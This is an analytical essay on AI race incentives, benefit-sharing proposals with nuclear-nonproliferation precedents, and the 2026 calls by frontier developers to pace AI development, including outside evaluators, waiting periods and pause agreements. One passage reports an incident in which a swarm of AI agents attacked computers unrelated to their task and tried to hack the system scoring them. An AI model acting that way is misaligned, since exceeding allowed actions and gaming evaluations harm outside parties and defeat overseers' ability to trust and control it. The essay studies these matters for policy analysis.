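In the race model, a leader can afford to be careful if its rival would not lose much by coming second. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce enmity, but they do not work out the effect of a promise to share. The earlier illustration gives an idea of it. A safe AI is again worth v to each side and a further B to the winner. Now the leader promises the follower a share, a, of B, and the follower sees a chance, q, that the leader will keep its word. If the follower would keep the whole prize after winning itself, its enmity is

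e = (1 − aq)B/(v + B)

With v = 60, B = 240 and a lead of 0.2, some possible promises give these results:

| Promise to the follower | Enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75 |
| Half of B, fully believed | 0.4 | 0.5 | 90 |
| Three quarters of B, fully believed | 0.2 | 1 | 120 |
| Half of B, with a 10% chance of payment | 0.76 | 0.26 | 47 |

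The last column multiplies the chance that the AI is safe by what the leader keeps after paying what it promised. If the follower believes the promise, the leader profits from sharing, because it gives up 120 of its 300 but doubles its chance of getting anything. If the follower doubts the promise, a leader that keeps its word takes almost as much risk as before and still hands over the money, so it ends up worse off than if it had promised nothing.

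The follower has good reason to doubt that the leader will pay. Once the leader has won safely, the race is over, so paying would mean giving up 120 for nothing in return. A vague promise, such as a pledge to benefit all of humanity, is even less convincing. It specifies no amount, payer or date, so nobody could show that the winner had broken it.

What the leader shares also matters. If sharing chips halved enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 but also let the follower halve the gap, the leader's safety would stay at 0.25. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling in which sharing technology leads a lagging country to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing money or medicines carries less of this risk, although the follower could spend the money on chips.

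### Nuclear help in return for inspections

The closest precedent began in 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a programme of international help with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Brown writes in *Controlling the ‘Absolute Weapon’* that the agency's purpose was to reduce countries' incentives to seek nuclear weapons. Its staff help countries with civilian technology and run safeguards, which are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material or misusing civilian sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later extended this exchange of help for oversight to most of the world.

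Some countries have accepted stricter terms. Cleary recounts that the United Arab Emirates in 2009, and later Taiwan, gave up making nuclear fuel in return for civilian nuclear cooperation with the United States. This was a real concession, because making fuel can bring a country very close to making a bomb.

The danger of civilian nuclear assistance is that it can teach countries how to build weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this with more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the odds. Fuhrmann concluded that every kind of nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

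*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined aid from the IAEA, the most widely available kind. It found that countries receiving the agency's help with the fuel cycle, the processing of nuclear fuel before and after use, were more likely to seek weapons. This result is awkward for anyone who wants to copy the bargain, because the agency that provided the help also carries out the inspections.

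Other researchers disputed how far the danger extends. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's research links proliferation to sensitive help, such as bomb designs or uranium enrichment technology, which suggests that other kinds of help could be safer. Hymans (2011) argued that civilian cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

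The most detailed reply, Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), counts power reactors instead of agreements. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, compared with 0.20 per cent for other countries. But the higher figure is based on only about four weapons programmes. When Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, the difference shrank and was far from statistically significant. In seven of his nine models, countries with nuclear energy had slightly lower odds of seeking weapons, though in one model their odds were 40 per cent higher. He acknowledges that so few countries have sought the bomb that a real effect would be hard to detect.

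Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because Fuhrmann measured agreements related to nuclear power and Miller measured power programmes. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed such agreements without ever starting to build a power reactor. Training and research may spread the ability to make weapons, while a working power industry gives outsiders influence over what a country does with that ability. Miller points out that a power programme attracts inspectors and intelligence agencies and depends on imports. Only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 had nuclear power. North Korea and Israel, which had no energy programme, built reactors for weapons in secret.

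The record is also an imperfect test of a strict exchange of help for oversight, because much of the help had other purposes. In a separate study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found very little evidence that concern about proliferation explained which countries received help. He argued that suppliers used nuclear aid to strengthen their allies, their enemies' enemies and, if the suppliers were democracies, other democracies.

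Roberts warns that nobody can rely on the nuclear safeguards system to react quickly enough when a country diverts material to its military. IAEA members also disagree on how to treat countries that may have broken the rules, and the agency has to promote nuclear power while policing it. An international body that both handed out AI access and inspected the recipients would face the same conflict.

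The nuclear case suggests that suppliers should offer benefits they can later withdraw. A supplier can cut off access to an AI model that runs on its own computers, as it can stop shipments of reactor fuel, but it can't take back a downloaded model any more than it can take back a physicist's training. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. A similar AI treaty would mostly restrict countries that are behind, although most frontier development happens in the countries that are ahead.

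### Proposals for sharing AI's gains

Under the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise, before they make enormous profits, to donate a meaningful part of any profits above a very high threshold. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the threshold could be a sizeable fraction of world economic output, and that companies would be more likely to pay if the promise were legally binding from the start. The people who receive the money would not have to do anything in return. In the race model, the clause could reduce enmity, but it would not secure any inspections.

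OpenAI began with a similar arrangement, in which its non-profit would receive any returns above a cap on shareholders' profits. By early 2025, Dennis and colleagues were citing reports that the company planned to abandon this model to attract investors. The reported plan suggests that a company may revise such a promise, if it can, as keeping it becomes more expensive.

Conditions matter more in "Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for a coalition of countries, probably led by the United States. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, members would regulate AI safety at home, agree not to spread harmful capabilities, and share the benefits. Amodei proposed a similar coalition of democracies in June 2026. It would later admit other countries that met its standards "in exchange for the enormous benefits of membership". Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and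 Amodei does not explain who would inspect members or what would happen to one that cheated.

Both coalitions would find it easiest to recruit countries that have little chance of winning the race. Those countries could still help control chips and catch criminals who misuse AI. But to reduce the pressure on an American leader, the offer would have to include China, its closest rival. Dennis and colleagues consider this possible if the United States were so far ahead that it wanted to reassure its competitors, though they expect it to be much harder politically than sharing with friendly countries.

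Nick Bostrom's 2025 "Open Global Investment" model would let foreigners own shares instead of relying on promises. Private companies would develop human-level AI under rules that the host government sets, with wide international shareholding and protection against expropriation. Investors would own their shares before anyone had won, so the winner would have to seize those shares to deny them the benefits, rather than simply fail to pay. The host government might still seize them, and poor countries would need someone to buy shares for them. The model could reduce hostility between countries, but it could also give more people a reason to want faster development, since shareholders everywhere would gain from faster growth.

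### Offers to workers and voters

Companies and governments make domestic offers mainly to get voters to accept AI, since voters have no frontier models to inspect. Fortune (2026) reported in June that President Trump was talking about "giving back something to the public" and expected the idea to be popular. A public dividend would do this directly, with the government taxing AI companies, or owning part of them, and paying every citizen a share.

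Anthropic (2026) published its own economic proposals that month, arranged by how much unemployment AI causes. If unemployment were around 5 per cent, which is close to normal, Anthropic would expand the federal investment accounts that American children receive at birth. Young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI would get accounts first, followed eventually by everyone of working age. According to the announcement that accompanied Amodei's June essay, these accounts can hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants them to be able to hold shares in AI companies too. People could use the money to retrain or move to a new job.

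Anthropic also proposed wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Someone who went from earning $60,000 to $45,000 might get up to $15,000 a year, subject to a cap. American evidence suggests that this gets more people back to work and pays for itself, but the company acknowledges less encouraging results from Canada and Germany.

For 10 per cent unemployment, Anthropic's main proposal is longer unemployment benefits. For unemployment above historical peaks, it lists ideas such as a basic income, taxes on AI use and public funds that own stakes in AI, but says it is not ready to advocate specific policies. It has since set up a $200 million research fund, saying more evidence is needed on which measures might work.

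The accounts would grow slowly. A $1,000 deposit earning 7 per cent a year would be worth just under $2,000 after ten years, too little to replace a salary for long. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term. They could affect politics sooner, because voters whose savings include AI shares have a reason to oppose rules that would hold the companies back. Wage insurance doesn't give people that financial stake, though it may make them less afraid of AI. Both policies seem more likely to make people patient with AI than to make them support inspecting it.

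Anthropic released these proposals alongside its plan for mandatory safety tests and called them two sides of the same challenge. But neither depends on the other, so Congress could create the accounts and reject the tests. To tie them together in a bargain, a law could, for example, give AI companies the single national rulebook they want only if they accepted both outside testing and a levy to fund the accounts. Unions that want the levy and safety groups that want the testing might then support the same law.

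Under the framework, Anthropic would support rules to manage how fast firms replace workers if unemployment reached about 10 per cent, as long as the rules applied to every firm. Such rules would slow the use of AI, but companies could go on training stronger models. The rules also seemed far from taking effect and may never apply, so Anthropic gives up little by supporting them. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the company's own economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI in the United States so far.

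Even the milder ideas were far from being adopted in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Anthropic's proposals went well beyond anything under serious consideration there, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) described the many competing plans for helping workers as "a soup, not a plan".

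### Who could make the winner pay

No international court could force a country that was far ahead in AI to share its gains. Rich countries break much smaller promises. In 2023, only five of 31 met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, according to Dennis and colleagues. Promises made within one country are safer because the government can tax a company that refuses to pay, but only if the government stays in charge. Amodei himself warns that companies have sometimes grown powerful enough to capture the state.

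If the leader hands over shares or money while the race is still on, the follower doesn't have to trust what the leader will do after winning. But the follower might then break its own side of the deal, so the two would probably have to make the exchange in small steps. Depending on other countries can also give the leader a reason to keep its promises. The United States needs Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to help supply or control advanced chips, and they could retaliate if it broke a promise. Most countries that would receive benefits have nothing comparable to withhold, and even these four would lose their leverage if AI enabled the United States to do without them.

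The recipient's promise is easier to enforce, because the leading country can cut off the recipient's access. Dennis and colleagues warn that the leading country could use this power to coerce recipients. It could restrict technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. It could also wait until a poorer country's hospitals relied on its models before making new demands.

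Some benefits are much easier to withdraw than others, and some are more dangerous to share:

| What the leader shares | Can it withdraw the benefit? | Could this spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on its own computers | Yes, at any time | Somewhat, but it can watch for misuse |
| A downloadable model | No | Yes, and nobody can recall it |
| Chips | Only future deliveries | Yes, if people use them to train stronger models |
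| Money | Only future payments | Indirectly, since money can buy chips |
| A new drug | Only future supplies | Very little |

Access to a model running on the supplier's computers is fairly safe to share because the supplier can monitor it and cut it off, but a recipient has good reason not to build its public services on something it could suddenly lose. Medicines are a better basis for trust because a country with the right and the ability to make a drug can keep treating patients whatever happens to the agreement.

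### Whether anyone has accepted such a bargain

Many countries have accepted nuclear inspections as part of a deal that gave them access to civilian nuclear technology. AI has no comparable agreement. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues found no comprehensive global scheme for sharing AI's benefits. That December, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI governance still lacked systematic mechanisms for doing so. Two months later, the New Delhi summit endorsed shared benefits but did not ask anyone to accept inspections.

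Existing programmes resemble ordinary foreign aid and trade promotion. The American government has pledged $100 million to widen access to AI in developing countries, and China has promised them infrastructure and AI products. Dennis and colleagues describe how such programmes can win allies and customers, but don't mention either country requiring recipients to admit inspectors. Governments also have limited control over what they can offer. Tech Policy Press lists the fact that private companies lead the industry among the obstacles to sharing, along with national security controls and the lack of common rules.

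More basically, the countries with the most to gain from AI access mostly have no frontier developers to inspect. A share of the profits might persuade Kenya to audit its data centres, but it gives OpenAI no reason to admit evaluators, because OpenAI already has the models. A leading company would want something it lacks, such as electricity, building permits, government contracts or protection from lawsuits. Its own government controls most of these and could make them conditional on outside testing without an agreement with any other country.

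## The 2026 calls to slow down in order to secure the benefits

Between June and November 2026, people who build frontier AI published several appeals to slow its development, citing its benefits as one reason for caution. In September, Anthropic unilaterally promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and it asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

### From an option to a plan

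In the earliest appeal, a June post, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wrote that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier development "to enable societal structures and alignment research to keep up" (quoted in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). Scientific American reported that Anthropic planned to spend the following months asking governments, researchers and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown could work. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for the tools to slow down but not for a slowdown.

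On 12 September Amodei said that two developments had convinced him it was time to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was scoring it.

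The incident did little damage. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Both developments concern danger, and he had been promising cures since 2024, so the promised benefits cannot explain why he called for a slowdown in September.

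### How the September essay uses the benefits

Amodei began with cures. He told the story of his father's death and added that he himself had survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then argued that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is "reckless". He wrote that Anthropic had always looked for a middle way.

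The dilemma rules out never building AI and building it at full speed, but allows every pace in between. Choosing a pace requires estimating how much each month of delay would reduce both the benefits and the danger, which Bostrom's timing rule is meant to help with. Amodei believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. He forecast cures in five to ten years, so a delay of that length would make the wait 10 to 40 percent longer, or slightly less if researchers kept making progress with existing models.

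At Dreamforce he compared his three-step plan to dealing with faulty brakes in a car, according to 정. The manufacturer first checks its own practices and spends more on safety, then the industry agrees on standards, and finally countries cooperate.

First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods and finished models. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

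Anthropic could take only the first step on its own. Evaluators make later promises to slow down more credible, but they do not slow development. The essay's immediate result was therefore more oversight at one company, and any slowdown depended on competitors and governments.

In the essay, Amodei also proposed holding China back through export controls on chips and action against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. These measures could widen the American lead, but they could also make Beijing less willing to join the agreement he wanted.

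### Why he rejected a pause in 2023

Amodei still thinks the pause that campaigners asked for in March 2023 would have made little sense then, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, and were not capable of much deception or of serious cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes current models as an almost endless gold mine of insight into what can go wrong.

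This resembles Bostrom's case for hurrying first and pausing late. But alignment research is only one use for the time a pause provides. Governments could have spent 2023 training inspectors, writing laws and working out how to verify an agreement, none of which required a deceptive model to study. Amodei says that pacing would give society more time for public deliberation, as a pause in 2023 would have too. Clark and Favaro want to let "societal structures" catch up, and that work could also have started earlier.

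### The replies

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all expressed sympathy with Amodei's concerns. They broadly agreed about the danger, but their support gave little indication of how much each would slow down. Late in September Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that the company was meanwhile reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If OpenAI can raise that much privately, postponing the listing does not force it to slow its research.

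Jensen Huang mainly replied that safety and speed do not conflict. At Dreamforce he called safety an engineering problem and said that with good enough testing, companies could be both fast and safe. According to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, and that companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". His 0 per cent estimate does not cover the smaller accidents that some people worry about.

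Huang expected AI to create jobs and increase the use of software, and he had spoken of American prosperity. But his case barely depends on these benefits, because if going faster adds no danger, even a small benefit is reason enough to hurry. He and Amodei both expect AI to do a great deal of good, and disagree about the size of the danger.

President Trump came closer to arguing from AI's benefits. He refused to "stifle growth" of something he expected to be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and said in the same post that America was ahead of China and that he intended to keep it there. This is the argument that America must secure the benefits before its rivals do. He did not say in the post who would be worse off if the technology came a year later.

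David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, preferred voluntary restraint. When the companies signed a White House agreement on safety at the end of September, he said they were "accepting responsibility" and credited the president's leadership. His point was that the companies could deal with the problem without new laws, which is a claim about regulation rather than AI's benefits.

In the remarks that Hong and Basu report, none of these three opponents says that more patients would die if development slowed. Amodei had made that point vividly himself, and he had promised that progress would still seem fast. Huang had a further reason to leave it out, because saying that people will die from delay invites a comparison with those who might die from haste, and he denied that haste posed that risk.

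Others thought the proposals did too little. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Olle Häggström, who had criticised Bostrom's paper, compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei was offering to slow to about 50 km/h when he should have stopped the car.

### The charge of self-interest

Many critics doubted Amodei's motives more than his reasoning. The June blog post called a pause "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, which would keep earning while its competitors made no progress. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train" about self-improvement. Huang told CBS that people who spread fear about the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons".

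The September essay gives some support to this suspicion. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without making them give up their commercial advantage or America's lead. He probably meant this to reassure companies that might otherwise refuse. But a slowdown that preserves everyone's position suits whichever company is ahead, and in September that was arguably Anthropic.

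*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) made a stronger criticism, because it holds even if Amodei is sincere. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But Anthropic was winning that competition, preparing to list its shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He argued that a company in that position should not decide the pace. OpenAI had written much the same in June, saying that no single laboratory should decide it.

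Huang accused the companies of "not asking for more laws" but asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have". He was wrong that Amodei wanted no new laws, since Amodei had released a legislative proposal on model testing in June. His claim that the companies wanted relief from existing laws has some basis, because companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

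On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competition law generally protects customers from rivals who agree to supply less, so the suit comes close to treating the harm from delay as a legal injury to people who pay for chatbots. Even if the subscribers lose, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the coordination in Amodei's second step.

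### A voluntary accord and outside evaluators

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was "a start".

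Nvidia and Anthropic could both sign the accord because it covered checking models and did not limit the pace of development. The same day, OpenAI presented products that would make AI more independent, including a new personal assistant. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming series of safety failures. Those failures probably did more to persuade the companies to take part than any essay about the cures AI could bring.

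Anthropic carried out its own promise within about a month. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so the evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions.

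According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the arrangement, the team has six people. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand the removal of information in certain narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a particular removal was justified.

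In early November METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR said that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

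Anthropic said the removals were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who wants the field to slow down has a good reason to keep such information secret, and so does someone who wants to stay ahead of it. Secrecy also makes coordination harder, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

METR published one disagreement with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted Anthropic's judgement that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that a well-informed outsider disagreed about the warning.

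### The November essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again began with medicine. He recalled starting his career as a biologist, looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and moving into AI because he thought it would speed up that work. He then argued that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and safeguard their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He concluded that people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

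He still considered a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. His fear of authoritarian rivals would be a reason to continue even without the promised cures.

Zvi Mowshowitz found the opening the most frustrating part of Amodei's essays. He complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. This is a fair objection to using benefits as reassurance. Readers who learn that AI could cure a disease learn how much they would gain if developers kept it under control, but not whether careful developers can do so. Amodei does point to safeguards and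 to methods for looking inside models, and his argument that AI can be controlled has to rest on these rather than on the cures.

Amodei also defended Anthropic's strategy of leading by example, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admitted that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was therefore racing towards both safer practices and superintelligence, and that it could encourage good practices from second place.

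The essay outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. Amodei wanted the law to let states set stricter rules in most areas and to leave companies' existing liability for harm intact. Both positions are evidence against Huang's claim that the laboratories mainly wanted relief from the law.

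### A speed limit of fourteen days

Under the proposed speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to stop short of what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding.

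Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interpreted the difference as a sign of pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how little time a 14-day wait per generation of models would gain. If six more generations separate the world from an AI that nobody can stop, the waits add up to 84 days. He now thought his car metaphor had been too generous, and that Amodei was slowing the car from 90 km/h to about 85.

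Even 84 days assumes that no progress happens during the wait. In practice, researchers could go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make their work s times faster than the old one does. By the same reasoning as for a delayed cure, a wait of d days then sets them back by d(1 − 1/s) days. With an illustrative s of 2, the waits have these effects:

| Wait per model | Time gained over six models, if work stops | Time gained over six models, if work continues at half speed | Models needed to gain a year at half speed |
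|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 52 |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 12 |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 8 |

A 14-day wait therefore cannot provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Even the longer waits would take many generations of models to add up to that much time, unless a new model sped up research much more than this. A short wait might still be useful as a checkpoint, because it gives evaluators two weeks to find faults in a model before the model can pass them on.

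Häggström objected most to Amodei's condition for the longer wait: Amodei wanted all companies to adopt it but would not do so alone. In Häggström's view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever competitors do. Amodei could answer that a company that stops alone gives up its influence over the others, but this answer depends on the race to the top working as well as he thinks.

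### Delays to training and release

Anthropic directly delayed frontier development when it postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would wait longer if security had not improved enough by then. It had moved staff to security and monitoring, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times also reported that Anthropic had put off the full internal use of one frontier model and had recently paused the general release of new ones.

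These are better evidence than the September endorsements because they concern training runs and releases. A delay of six weeks or more is also several times longer than the new waiting period. But the account comes from Anthropic, and a company can postpone training for reasons it does not disclose. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the decision. METR's team could investigate other possible reasons by checking whether Anthropic had the chips, data and staff to begin in November.

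The paused releases are harder to interpret. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models, on unspecified criteria. A laboratory that holds back a model in these conditions may be exercising restraint, or it may expect the government to block the release.

Investors did not seem to expect the delays to cost Anthropic much. Its shares, which had dipped below their listing price of $83 the week before, rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, though that is only one day's movement.

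The law changed more slowly. By August, three states had passed laws requiring safety frameworks from frontier developers, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for federal legislation. Congress was also considering many measures. But Amodei's November principles were still an early outline, and the three bills he backed in his discussion of China (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) were meant to restrain China. The bills might protect the American lead his plan relies on, but they would not make American laboratories delay training their next models.

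### Pausing alone and pausing together

LawAI objects to any plan that leaves China out because, if America paused and China did not, the danger might move to Chinese models, which would eventually overtake American ones. Gan (2026) examined this objection in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a model of two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. In the model, copying closes a little over a tenth of the capability gap each month:

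follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × gap

At the start, copying provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. This gives a leader some room to pause alone, but only for a while.

The danger to the world depends on both countries. When the leader pauses alone, the follower keeps training more capable models, and Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive. Some rules that make the leader safer can therefore make the world less safe. In Gan's example, this happens with a monthly limit on risk and with a lag on the models that laboratories use for research, which resembles Amodei's waiting period. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. The result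 applies to rules for a whole country facing a rival at full speed, so it does not show that one company's 14-day wait is harmful.

If both countries pause and continue their safety research, neither falls behind the other and both face less danger. Each still has a reason to advance in secret, so the agreement requires monitoring. They can sustain it as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each side gains from cooperating. A race is also a stable outcome, since neither country wants to be the only one to stop.

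The bargain gets harder to keep over time because computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the later a country breaks the agreement, the less time it needs to reach the frontier. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. Monitoring becomes too expensive once the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If both sides also carry out safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. Without that research, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start.

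These dates depend on assumed national interests and on the same forecasters' scenario that Gan used to estimate the value of an early pause. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which leaves less time than the example allows, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

On the example's figures, an agreement could provide the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. It would fall far short of the pause from 2035 to 2040 that the AI Futures Project proposes for America and China, unless monitoring became much cheaper or the two countries also limited how much computing power they built.
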